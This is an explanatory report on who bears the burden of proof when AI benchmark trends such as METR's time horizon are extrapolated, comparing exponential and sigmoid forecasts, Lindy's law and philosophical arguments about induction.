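# Who bears the burden of proof when an AI benchmark trend is extrapolated

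## What the dispute is about

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on a trend line: a curve that someone fits to past test results and then extends beyond them. The best-known example comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a task, counted in the time a skilled human would need for it, an AI system can complete half the time. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traced the figure from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company Anthropic released in February 2026. AI researchers and Wall Street investors alike study the chart for signs that the boom is tapering off or speeding up, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

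In this report, extrapolators are people who expect a benchmark trend to continue over the period in question. Doubters expect it to slow or stop within that period, or deny that it supports a forecast at all. The two sides dispute whether, when scores have risen steadily for years, doubters must explain what will stop the rise or extrapolators must explain what will keep it going.

On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, to its chart at around 16 hours. Alarm spread on Twitter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, tried to calm it in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointing out that the chart covers only software tasks and only a 50% success rate. On 15 May, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander criticized a common reply to such charts, that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, meaning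 that fast growth always flattens out in the end. Alexander (2026) granted that this is "technically true", but argued that if someone claims AI capabilities "will never reach some particular scary level", then "the burden is on them ...". He said they should produce their own model of AI progress or, if they have none, explain why they do not expect the trend to follow Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already.

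A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, summarized the essay differently, complaining that according to Alexander, whenever someone games a benchmark to get a rising chart, "it's YOUR responsibility to prove how and why that trend can't continue indefinitely."

The commenter's version differs from what Alexander wrote in three ways. Alexander was writing about whether AI will reach a certain level, but the commenter wrote about whether growth will continue forever. AI could pass a dangerous level and stop soon afterwards, and Alexander says outright that no process can keep growing forever. He also addressed a person who makes a claim of their own ("never"), whereas the commenter's "you" seems to be anybody who looks at the chart and is unimpressed. Finally, the commenter took Alexander's request for an explanation, which can be tentative and incomplete, as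 a demand for proof.

The commenter does have a point, though. Alexander wrote of a trend in "AI capabilities", which assumes that a rising chart shows rising capabilities. Someone who thinks developers have gamed the test sees no such trend and has nothing to explain away. Alexander's demand also applies to more people than the word "never" suggests. He expects even a doubter with no model of AI progress to justify departing from Lindy's law, so someone with only a hunch that progress will slow still has to give some justification.

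### Four statements that people run together

Much of the quarrel comes from sliding between these:

- The trend will end some day.
- The trend will end before a stated date.
- The trend will end below a stated level.
- There is no good reason to expect the trend to continue.

No serious party disputes that the trend will end some day, and Alexander concedes this in his second paragraph. METR fits an exponential to its data, but it defends that choice by pointing to the absence of any slowdown so far, which is a claim about the past. The agreement settles very little, because it is consistent with the trend stopping in 2027 or in 2060. Alexander objects to inferring, from the fact that growth always flattens, that a curve approaching a line marked "High" will stay below it. That inference also needs a premise about where the curve will flatten.

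People do dispute claims about dates. These claims are ordinary forecasts and can turn out wrong. Alexander gives the example of a team from Wharton, the business school, that fitted several curves to METR's data in early 2026 and predicted a bend. According to him, the next model released did not follow the predicted bend.

People also dispute claims about levels, which need not include a date. In a follow-up essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander addressed the objection that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can never become artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. He named Marcus and the AI researcher Yann LeCun as sceptics who think the field took a wrong turn with these models. Someone with that view can accept that benchmark scores will keep climbing for years.

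A doubter can be right about when a trend will end but wrong about the level it will reach. Suppose a system can do 16-hour tasks half the time, and this length doubles every four months, which is close to METR's estimate for models since 2023. If growth stops after 18 months, the length will have doubled four and a half times, to about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. A doubter who predicted that the trend would end within two years would be right, but one who predicted that AI would never manage a month's work would be wrong, while the same prediction about a year's work would be right. A prediction that the trend will stop soon should therefore not reassure anyone until they know how far away the level they fear is.

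The claim that there is no good reason to expect the trend to continue is about the evidence, not the future of the curve. Marcus came close to it in May when he wrote that "we don't know that the curves will keep going". He could be right even if the curves do keep going. In November, the technology writer Ramez Naam offered a different version in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argued from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that extensions of METR's line greatly overstate the length of real research task that AI can handle. His argument does not depend on the line bending, because the line could keep rising and still be a poor guide to what happens outside the test.

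Extrapolators reject this statement. Most of them count years of steady growth as a reason in itself, though a weak one, to expect more growth, and the dispute about the burden of proof centres on whether they are entitled to do so. But they can also make the mistake of concluding that the curve will reach some level because a doubter cannot say what would stop it first. Without such an explanation, the claim that the curve will stop short is unsupported, but it could still be true.

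### Exponentials and sigmoids

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every unit of time. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that first accelerates, then slows as it approaches a ceiling that it does not exceed. Alexander illustrates the comparison with an epidemic.

Suppose that one person in a town of 1,000 catches a disease, and that the total number of cases at first doubles every week. If nothing held the disease back, the total after *t* weeks would be 2 to the power *t*. In reality each patient meets more and more people who have already had the disease, so growth weakens as the total rises. The logistic curve, the standard sigmoid, expresses this with a single extra factor. If *x* is the total so far, *r* the initial growth rate and *K* the ceiling, then

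growth of *x* = *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*/*K*)

Without the bracket this is the exponential. The bracket is the damping, the part that produces the bend, and here *K* is 1,000.

| Week | Exponential | Logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 |

For five weeks the two columns differ by at most one case, because the damping in the bracket takes only about 3% off the growth rate when 31 people out of 1,000 have had the disease. A health officer who missed a single patient could not see the damping. By week 8 the gap is a fifth, and by week 14 the exponential gives many times more cases than the town has people.

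A sigmoid stops speeding up and starts slowing down at its inflection point, which on a logistic curve is at half the ceiling. In this town, that is just before week 10, at 500 cases. The weekly number of new cases peaks there and then falls. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the exponential is a straight line, and the logistic curve gradually bends below it well before the inflection point.

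If 10,000 people had lived in the town, the count in week 5 would have been 32 instead of 31. Early counts are therefore almost useless for estimating the ceiling, which is partly why METR did not fit a logistic curve to its own data. The health officer can at least look up the town's population, but nobody has a comparable number for AI.

### The measures in the debate

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks have a maximum score, usually 100%, so scores that approach it must level off even if the systems keep improving. Saturation means that scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between systems. On a chart, it can look the same as a plateau, which is a slowing or halt in the underlying ability. Because an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, on a single test may reflect only saturation, the debate is mostly about two measures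 that have no fixed maximum.

METR's time horizon is the better known. METR staff introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Where it has no reliable timings it uses estimates.
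2. It runs an AI system on the same tasks, normally six times each.
3. It fits a curve that gives the system's chance of success for each length of task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve in the last step is also logistic, but it describes one system across easy and hard tasks, so it has no bearing on whether the trend over the years is a sigmoid. The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how hard the task is for people, not how long the system works, and the system usually finishes much sooner.

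In January 2026 METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, with a range of 170 to 729 for the last. METR corrected a mistake in its method in March, so later values differ somewhat. In the January release, the doubling time was about seven months for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. People in this debate who speak of an exponential usually mean this series.

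The time horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR can measure it only as far as its longest tasks allow. Since May 2026, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had at that time. In November it released an update whose title describes capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that the new version contains far longer tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that results are weaker on tasks that call for judgment.

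The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines scores from many benchmarks, 41 in its overview, into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Results from AI systems that have taken several of the benchmarks show which are harder, and a system earns a higher value for doing well on those. As old tests saturate, newer and more difficult ones extend the scale upwards, which is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* advertised it as "saturation-proof".

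An index value has no unit and is meaningful only in comparison with other values. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reported values of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November 2026, more than the earlier trend would have predicted. At the most recent reading, neither measure shows a visible bend that a doubter could cite, so the argument must be about what to expect without one.

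### Burden of proof in court, in conversation and in one's own head

A burden of proof is a duty to give reasons, and if the side that bears it gives none, the other side's claim stands. The phrase comes from the law. A court must reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, so the law fixes in advance which side loses in that case. In a criminal trial, the prosecution loses, because most legal systems treat convicting an innocent person as a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. An acquitted defendant may still be guilty, and a juror may privately think so.

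The Hacker News commenter's phrase "responsibility to prove" sounds legal, but AI forecasting has no judge, and the parties have never agreed on a standard of proof or on which mistake is worse. A government that prepares for a capability that never arrives wastes money, but being unprepared for one that does arrive may be much worse. Considerations like these can justify acting as if a trend will continue, but they don't make it more likely to continue.

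Conversation follows a looser custom, in which anyone who asserts something should give reasons when challenged, and the challenger should then respond to those reasons. "AI will reach this level by 2030" and "AI will stop short of this level" are both assertions, so whoever makes either one should be ready to defend it. Someone who says only "you have not convinced me" has made no claim about the trend and needs at most to answer the reasons given. The conversation can end with the disagreement unresolved.

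People forming their own beliefs have no opponent to hand the burden of proof to. Someone choosing a career or deciding whether to build a data centre acts on some expectation about the next few years, even if it is unstated. The relevant question is what they should expect by default, before they have a specific reason to expect something else. This default can be a spread of probabilities over when the trend will end, rather than a yes or no. Evidence can shift those probabilities gradually, whereas a verdict changes only when the evidence crosses a threshold. A doubter may have no obligation to justify their doubt to Alexander in conversation, but may still need to estimate how likely the curve is to rise for another two years.

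Alexander's argument draws on both customs. He places a burden on "someone" who "claims" that AI will never reach a given level, which is the rule of conversation, and he supports it with a "default expectation", which is a rule for belief. A reader could agree that anyone who says "never" owes an explanation, but still think Lindy's law is the wrong starting point for someone who has made no claim.

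## The view that doubters must say what will stop the trend

The case for putting the burden on doubters does not depend on a prediction that AI will keep improving. Alexander asks what people must believe if they look at a rising curve and conclude that they have nothing to fear from it. His argument has five steps:

1. Every exponential ends, but that fact gives neither a date nor a height.
2. "AI will stop below this level" does give a height, so it is a forecast and needs support of its own.
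3. Whoever makes the forecast either has a model of what drives AI progress or has none.
4. Someone with a model should show it and say where it differs from existing ones.
5. Someone without a model should start from the default for processes that nobody understands, which Alexander takes to be Lindy's law.

### What the argument asks of a doubter

A chart that extends an exponential without a bend can look naive, because every exponential ends. In the discussion around *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, one participant argued that people need constant reminders of this because they see a line going up and make foolish financial decisions. Another replied that an exponential can describe the near future well without implying anything about what comes later. Adding a bend will tend to make the model worse if forecasters have no grounds for placing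 it. This is a fair defence of a short forecast, though readers of such charts often want to know about the later period too.

Alexander is arguing with someone who concludes from the slogan about sigmoids that there is no need to worry. If a certain level of AI capability would be dangerous, a person who gives AI an even chance of reaching it has good reason to worry. Only a firm belief that AI will stop short justifies calm, so the burden of proof falls on people who confidently deny that AI will reach that level. People who merely say they don't know don't bear that burden, but they can't offer their uncertainty as reassurance.

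A doubter can meet the burden by explaining the process behind the curve. This is easy for epidemics, since the size of the population is known. Alexander's harder example is the airspeed record, which by his account rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits, then replaced it with a better one. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since the last one, the ramjet, reached its limit. Alexander thinks that a smart engineer could have predicted that limit, and that a smart economist could have foreseen that no country would pay for the next technology.

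Anyone who predicts where a whole trend will end has to explain both why the current technology will stop improving and why nothing will replace it in time to continue the trend. An engineer in the propeller era could have correctly calculated the top speed of propeller planes and still been wrong about the future airspeed record, because jets took over.

For AI, Alexander asks whether doubters have estimated the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress (improvements in the methods for building AI systems). He also asks whether they know the AI Futures Timeline Model, an existing attempt at this kind of forecast, and where they think such work goes wrong. He reports that the forecasters who have tried hardest to understand the dynamics think developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. A doubter may distrust all of these forecasters, but then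 has no alternative model and falls back on the default, Lindy's law. Alexander dates the trend from 2019, so the law gives a middle estimate of about seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

Alexander's own description of the field shows that people don't divide neatly into those with a model and those without one. Forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost. They are unsure how long researchers will keep finding new ways to generate training data as the old sources run short. They don't know why scaling laws, the regular patterns by which larger AI systems perform better, hold or whether they might stop. Most serious doubters also have only a partial model. They can name a real limit, such as a shortage of text to train on, but can't say what might get round it. The natural advice is to start from the default and adjust it for what one knows, but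 this leaves open how much a known limit should count.

### Known obstacles and unknown ways round them

A separate argument, nine months older than Alexander's essay, suggests that it should count for less than people think. In August 2025, Lizka added a note about sceptics of extrapolation to *Lizka's Quick takes* (2021), a running page of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. These sceptics say that successful extrapolators reached good answers by luck, because the particular trends they relied on have since hit limits.

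Lizka, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, thinks the success was no fluke. In the pattern she describes, someone points to a rising curve and perhaps names what is driving it. Someone else shows that this driver must run out, and it does, for example when engineers have no more room for transistors on a chip or companies run low on good training data. Then something unexpected fills the gap, and the quantity that people cared about keeps rising roughly in line with the naive forecast. In hindsight, the long curve consisted of several S-curves, each taking over from the one before.

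In a later comment, Lizka gave reasons why this might happen regularly. The drivers people can name are only part of what moves a trend, and there is often some broader force behind them, such as strong incentives to make progress by any means. It is also hard to imagine a method that nobody has discovered yet. A list of obstacles will therefore tend to be more complete than a list of ways around them, and forecasts based on the obstacles will tend to be too pessimistic.

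She quotes the technology writer Eric Drexler, who argued in *The Bypass Principle*, published in AI Prospects, that obstacles are "concrete and obvious in a way that alternatives are not". Drexler was mainly writing about how AI spreads through the economy. He expected, for example, that firms would automate parts of a programmer's job without waiting for an AI that can do all of it, and that new competitors would replace companies too rigid to reorganize. People who forecast benchmark scores could also overlook alternatives because obstacles are easier to see, but his examples are mostly predictions about AI and don't show how often people have made that error with past trends.

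The two arguments treat a well-informed doubter differently. For Alexander, a doubter who identifies a limit has begun to supply the model he asked for. Lizka would warn the same person that the trend may not end when one of its drivers does. Her conclusion is also more modest than Alexander's, because she assigns no burden of proof and only wants forecasters to give "some weight" to the curve continuing, as a counterbalance to reasoning about particular limits. She accepts that some quantities are bounded, and that nobody should extrapolate a baby's early growth to a weight of trillions of pounds by the age of ten.

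### Whether the next curve arrives on time

On the day Lizka posted her note, a commenter called titotal asked why every new development would arrive at exactly the right moment to keep the total exponential. If progress is a series of S-curves, there could be flat stretches between them, and the theory does not specify how long those last. He gave the example of the AI winters, periods when interest in the field and funding for it collapsed, which he said had lasted "literal decades".

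Ben West, another commenter, asked whether the AI winters had broken any measured trend. He said they are hard to see on a chart of how well computers play chess. He also cited Wikipedia's dates for them, 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, by which the longer one lasted thirteen years.

The chess example shows that a field can lose its funding and reputation while a measure of its performance keeps rising. But chess is only one measure, and an unusually favourable one, because chess programs of that period drew much of their strength from searching more positions per second. They improved whenever computers got faster, whether or not AI research was thriving. That fits Lizka's idea that other forces can keep a trend going, but it is little evidence about abilities that faster computers alone could not improve.

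Lizka conceded part of the point, replying that she had never meant progress would be exactly exponential and that she expected some variation. Her argument therefore supports long-run claims better than claims about a particular year. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, a two-year pause would leave the time horizon at roughly a tenth of the value on the trend line, so a trend-based forecast for the end of those two years would be badly wrong. The pause would give much less support to a doubter who had said that AI would never reach the forecast level, because growth could resume afterwards.

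In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that a replacement for large language models would arrive at about the right time because the failure of the old method would send everyone looking for a new one. While language models still turn more computing power into better results, AI companies have little reason to gamble on a replacement. If that stopped, he expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try out researchers' existing proposals, after which scaling would resume from where it left off. He adds that the five years between the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the release of ChatGPT were spent mostly on scaling up, which companies would not have to do again.

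This is a plausible mechanism, but Alexander gives no evidence that the search would take months rather than years. His own list of landmark discoveries jumps from the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of layered neural network, in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010. A gap that long is unlikely to recur, since the field was much smaller and computers much slower for most of those 43 years, but it shows that a replacement can take a long time to find.

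Alexander is answering sceptics who think language models can never become artificial general intelligence, and who often conclude that such a system is too distant to worry about. They have given a reason why the present technology will stop short, but they still need a reason to think its successor is far away. Alexander uses Lindy's law again to estimate roughly a 25% chance of an advance as important as language models within three years, and the same chance of one as important as deep learning within five. A doubter could reply that the easy discoveries have been made and the next will be harder. Alexander answers that fields usually attract more researchers as they age, which roughly cancels the effect, and that AI has attracted them unusually fast.

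### Which trends the rule has worked for

Under Lizka's note, Eli Rose questioned whether exponentials continue often enough to justify a general expectation that they will. He pointed to world population, which looks exponential over the past thousand years, though the factors driving it give good reasons to think it won't continue that way. West replied that predictions of an end to exponential population growth have a notoriously bad record.

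Gregory Lewis disagreed, noting that the population growth rate peaked about 60 years ago. Since then the world has added roughly a billion people every 12 years, which is linear growth. A billion people was a quarter of the population when it stood at four billion, but is only an eighth of today's roughly eight billion. Population is therefore an example of a long exponential trend that slowed, and a forecaster in the 1960s who extrapolated it would have been wrong. Lizka suggested that the slowdown might look like a blip if humanity eventually leaves the Earth. It may, but if a 60-year slowdown can count as a blip, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the rule.

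Rose then asked for which class of trends the rule had performed well, and how well. He thought it hard to object to giving past growth "some weight", but the disagreement was over how much weight it deserves against reasoning about causes. He gave the example of Spain, where someone who relied heavily on past growth in 2009 might have badly mispredicted the economy's next ten years. Nobody in the exchange answered with a count of successes and failures. Computer chips and training data are weak evidence for the rule because people already know that something filled the gap. The solar power and birth-rate forecasts in Alexander's essay have the same weakness, since he picked them as famous examples of experts saying too early that a trend would bend.

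Lewis agreed that nearly everything is an S-curve in the end, but showed that this barely narrows down when a trend will bend. For example, 1,000 people multiplying at 0.9% a year would take about 20,000 years to equal the number of atoms in the observable universe. As a starting point, he still guessed that one should lean weakly towards expecting a trend to bend soon, with many exceptions. He thought that knowing a trend's causes usually provides much better evidence, but he was not sure that it does for AI.

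Lewis's comment exposes the weakest part of Alexander's argument, which is its choice of default. Lewis could accept every step before that. A doubter who has no model and starts from Lewis's expectation has some reason to think the trend will bend soon, and Alexander could object only by showing that Lindy's law is a better starting point.

### Whether extrapolators owe the same

If people who say that AI will stop below a level must produce a model or accept the default, so must people who say that AI will reach it. The rule looks one-sided because Alexander addresses his closing demand only to those who say "never".

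One reply to this view is that the default gives a probability for both claims. At METR's seven-month doubling time, which covers the same years as Alexander's count from 2019, a time horizon of 16 hours would grow to about 170 hours in two years, or roughly a month's work. If the trend has a 22% chance of ending before then, someone who knows nothing else should give AI a 78% chance of reaching a month's work in that time and a 22% chance of falling short. An extrapolator who is certain that AI will get there is more confident than the default and needs to give a reason. A doubter who is certain that it won't needs a much stronger reason, because the doubter has gone from 22% to 100%, while the extrapolator has gone from 78% to 100%.

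The claim that AI will "never" do a month's work is stronger still, because it rules out every later date too. The trend could stop before reaching that point and resume later, so the claim's default probability must be below 22%. By contrast, a doubter who puts the chance of a stop within two years at 30% is close to the default and has little to explain.

On this reading, the further a forecast is from the default, in either direction, the more justification it needs, and over long periods this burden falls mainly on extrapolators. Under Lindy's law, the trend has only an even chance of lasting another seven years. That would be twelve doublings, enough to raise 16 hours to about 65,000, or more than 30 years of one person's work. An extrapolator who is confident of a level beyond that is departing from the default and has to explain what will keep the trend going for so long.

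The rule is fair to both sides only if they accept the same default. If the default were Lewis's expectation that trends tend to bend soon, the chance of reaching a month's work within two years would be lower than 78%, and an extrapolator who insisted on 78% would be the one departing from the default.

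## The view that extrapolators must say what keeps it going

Some doubters would place the burden of proof on extrapolators. They see a rising curve as a record of the past, which supports a forecast only once somebody has explained why the growth should continue. Until then, they think there is no expectation for them to argue against. Alexander supports their case in part, because he writes that the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to fully understand the process behind it. But he offers Lindy's law as a fallback for people who lack that understanding, whereas these doubters think such people have no basis for a forecast.

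If extrapolators fail to meet this burden, the chart gives no good reason to expect more growth, but that doesn't mean the trend will stop.

### Growth has to consume something

A September 2025 LessWrong post argued that all exponentials eventually become S-curves because growth uses something up, such as energy, materials or untapped gains in efficiency. Growth feeds further growth while supplies are plentiful, but as they run short, each gain makes the next one harder. The post therefore considered a growth model incomplete until it includes both growth's inputs and the rate at which growth exhausts them. It called an exponential fitted to past data half a model because such a fit includes neither.

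The writer thought humanity's growth so far was tiny compared with what is physically possible, and did not claim that its end was near. They would have accepted an exponential from someone who guessed roughly when it would fail or had a theory of why that point was far away. Their complaint was about people who offer neither because the question is hard.

Another participant gave the example of web traffic. People can spend only so many hours looking at web pages, so visits to a site must level off somewhere, even if nobody knows where. The participant said that people who modelled Wikipedia's growth started with an exponential and ended up with an S-shaped curve that was much more accurate.

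Tracking inputs can be useful even if the trend continues. The LessWrong writer criticized forecasters who, before 2025, expected language models to keep improving through sheer size. The writer argued that if they had asked when increasing size would stop working, they would have seen that later gains had to come from elsewhere. Extrapolators would dispute that it has stopped working, but the advice is sound either way, because a forecaster who knows which input is driving a trend can watch that input and may notice a problem before the curve bends.

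### The car and the speed of light

In May 2026 the same demand came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post that put the burden of proof on anyone who expects AI companies' revenue growth to slow dramatically. A commenter replied that nobody can predict what will happen next from the chart, because it contains no causes. Someone who watched a car accelerate and extended the trend indefinitely would conclude that the car will exceed the speed of light. A car that goes from 0 to 100 km/h in ten seconds would take about three and a half years to get there at that rate. Ten seconds of speedometer readings might fit the line closely, but estimating the car's top speed requires knowing about its engine and the air resistance.

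The commenter also extrapolated Anthropic's revenue, which they put at $100 million a year in 2023 and $30 billion in 2026. Six more years of growth at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion a year, about 24 times the world's current output. But world output also follows a trend, growing by 3 or 4% a year, and the two trends cannot both continue for that long. Someone who says that trends continue therefore has to give up one of them, and needs to think about what drives each trend to choose sensibly.

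The car example is a weaker objection to Alexander than it seems, because it shows that people who understand the causes of a trend should rely on that understanding rather than the chart, which he accepts. His argument is about people who don't understand the causes. A fairer comparison would be a passenger who has never seen a car and has watched the speedometer for ten seconds. The passenger could reasonably expect the speed to keep rising for another second, but would have little idea about the next hour. Alexander proposes using Lindy's law to decide what to expect between those two timescales.

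### Which trend is supposed to continue

The same data can support several incompatible predictions about how a trend will continue. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this problem the "new riddle of induction" in 1955, induction being reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, restates Goodman's example. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman's invented word "grue" means green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise, so every emerald examined so far is also grue. If past cases were enough to justify a prediction, they would support the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and, equally, the prediction that they will be blue.

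Grue is an artificial property, but growth curves raise the same problem without any invented words. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for its time horizon, each covering a different stretch of the same series. Starting from 16 hours, they lead to very different places in two years:

| Trend that continues | Doubling time | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 7 months | About 170 hours, or a month's work |
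| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 760 hours, or nearly five months' work |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 4,700 hours, or nearly two and a half years' work |

Someone else could expect the doubling time to keep shrinking, as it has so far, which would give an even higher figure. Another person could fit a sigmoid that has barely begun to bend. An extrapolator who predicts only that AI will manage a month's work within two years can accept any row of the table, since all three reach that level by then, but still has to rule out the sigmoid with something besides the past scores.

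Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks this extra ingredient is always a fact about the subject matter. He compares two inferences: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. The two have the same form, but chemists routinely rely on the first kind, while the second is unreliable. The inference about bismuth is justified because samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. No such fact supports the inference about wax, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

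Norton holds that all sound inferences of this kind depend on such facts, and sums up his theory as "All induction is local." He argues that a general principle such as "nature is uniform" can't replace those facts, because nature is uniform only in certain respects, and naming those respects requires particular facts. "Trends tend to continue" has the same weakness. Only some trends continue, and identifying them requires facts about specific subjects, such as computer chips or birth rates.

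Suppose five weekly counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. An exponential that doubles every week fits them exactly. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 500 also fits them once its values are rounded to whole numbers. Six weeks after the last count, the exponential has reached 1,024 and the logistic curve only 336. If the numbers are total cases of measles in a boarding school with 500 pupils, none of them immune, the exponential is impossible. If they are counts of bacteria, in thousands, in a large flask with enough food for many billions, the exponential is the better forecast for those six weeks. On Norton's theory, someone who doesn't know what the numbers count has no justification for preferring either curve.

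But Norton's theory doesn't quite establish the burden of proof that doubters want. He says that the licensing fact justifies an inference even if the person making it doesn't know that fact. People predicted sunrises successfully long before they knew why the sun rises, and an extrapolator could be relying on a real regularity in AI progress that nobody has identified. But the extrapolator couldn't tell this apart from luck. Norton's advice is to control the risk of an induction by learning more facts. That gives extrapolators a reason to investigate, but a forecast made without investigating isn't necessarily wrong.

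Philosophers also dispute whether good reasoning always needs local facts. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton, cites Thomas Kelly's view that the natural place to challenge Norton is in cases where people seem to reason well without knowing such facts. Alexander tries to reason this way when he applies Lindy's law to processes that nobody understands, so an extrapolator who relies on this use of the law has to reject Norton's theory.

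Steel (2005) raises a different objection in *The Facts of the Matter*, that the central disputes between theories of induction depend on judgments about its proper standards and aims, not on facts about the case. Two people could agree on everything known about chips and data centres and still disagree about how much evidence a forecast of AI progress needs, perhaps because one mainly fears a false alarm and the other fears being unprepared.

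### Forecasts that cover only the near future

One LessWrong commenter defended using an exponential for the near future only, comparing it to the law physics students learn for springs, in which force increases in proportion to stretch. The law fails if someone pulls hard enough, but it works for small stretches, and people can use it without knowing exactly where it fails. A teacher should tell students that it is an approximation but need not discard it. Similarly, the commenter suggested, a forecaster who makes no claim about the distant future can just end the chart's horizontal axis early.

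This also answers the car example, since an absurd result in three years doesn't discredit a forecast for the next second. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant said that AI revenue of $1 trillion to $3 trillion a year, still growing strongly, would be fairly strong evidence of transformative AI. If Anthropic kept up its growth rate of the previous three years, it alone would go from $30 billion to that level in about two years. That forecast may well be wrong, but it isn't shown to be wrong just because extending the same trend to 2032 gives an impossible $2.7 quadrillion.

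Another participant explained that adding a bend often makes a forecast worse because people who draw an S-curve tend to place the present at its midpoint. If growth has covered only 1% of the distance to the ceiling, the ceiling they draw is 50 times too low and the forecast goes wrong almost at once. Better curve-fitting is unlikely to help because, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out, small errors in the data can lead to very different predictions.

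The commenter who brought up springs had bet the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo $250 that the length of task AI can handle would grow more slowly than exponentially. They based the bet on a list of concrete facts about AI rather than on a fitted sigmoid. One can therefore defend the exponential as a short-range tool and still expect the trend to slow.

The LessWrong writer answered that people can be harmed by events they made no prediction about. An investor who leaves all their money in shares because they have no forecast for next month's market still loses money if the market crashes. This is a fair point about decisions whose effects last longer than the forecast. A company that builds a data centre to last fifteen years is betting on the later years even if its forecast covers only two. But the company should think about those years separately, and assuming a ceiling without evidence wouldn't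 make its bet any safer.

### How soon an exponential outruns its range

The comparison with springs has a weakness, which the commenter who made it partly acknowledged. Some people know how to calculate where a given material stops obeying the spring law, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent for AI's scaling laws. Radioactive decay, which another participant offered as a harmless exponential that must also end, is also better understood than AI scaling. Each atom has a fixed chance of decaying in a given period, so physicists know the curve will hold while plenty of atoms remain, and they can estimate how many there are.

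One participant found a further weakness when reconsidering their own defence of local models. They had pointed out that someone predicting where a baseball will land can treat gravity as constant, although it weakens with height. They later noticed that gravity pulls the ball back to where this approximation is good, whereas exponential growth carries a quantity out of the range where a local model is accurate. Even if that range were much wider, the quantity would leave it only a little later.

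Suppose the time horizon is 16 hours, initially doubles every four months and follows a logistic curve. If the ceiling is 1,600 hours, the growth rate will have fallen by 10% after about 14 months. If the ceiling is a thousand times higher, the same slowdown comes after about four and a half years, because a factor of a thousand is only about ten doublings. If the horizon instead rose by a fixed number of hours each month, reaching the corresponding level would take about a thousand times as long with the higher ceiling. So even if the ceiling is very high, an extrapolator can't assume that growth will take a very long time to slow.

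The same arithmetic lightens the burden for extrapolators who forecast dates. They don't need an accurate figure for the ceiling, since an error of a factor of a thousand moves the slowdown by little more than three years. People who want to know whether AI will reach a particular level do need one, because the same error makes their estimate of the final level wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### What would discharge the burden

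Some doubters who put the burden on extrapolators ask for little. The LessWrong writer would have accepted a wide range of guesses, and agreed that anyone who draws an S-curve has to justify that choice too.

An extrapolator could start by stating which resources the growth depends on and how much of them each doubling requires. Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon doubles every four months and that each doubling takes twice as much computing power. A two-year forecast involves six doublings and requires 64 times the computing power, while a five-year forecast involves fifteen doublings and requires nearly 33,000 times. The extrapolator would have to show that companies can obtain that much, or that better methods will reduce the need for it. Someone who forecasts only the next six months needs less than three times as much, and so has little to explain.

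If a known input is running out, the forecast can still be defensible if there is reason to expect a replacement. Lizka gave such a reason when she said strong incentives drive successive S-curves. But the reason has to be specific enough that it could be wrong. The commenter with the car example quoted the physicist David Deutsch, who asks for a "hard-to-vary account" of a trend's cause from anyone predicting that the trend will continue. The details of such an account can't be changed without spoiling the explanation. "Clever people will think of something" fails this test because it fits a trend that stalls for ten years before resuming just as well as one that continues without interruption.

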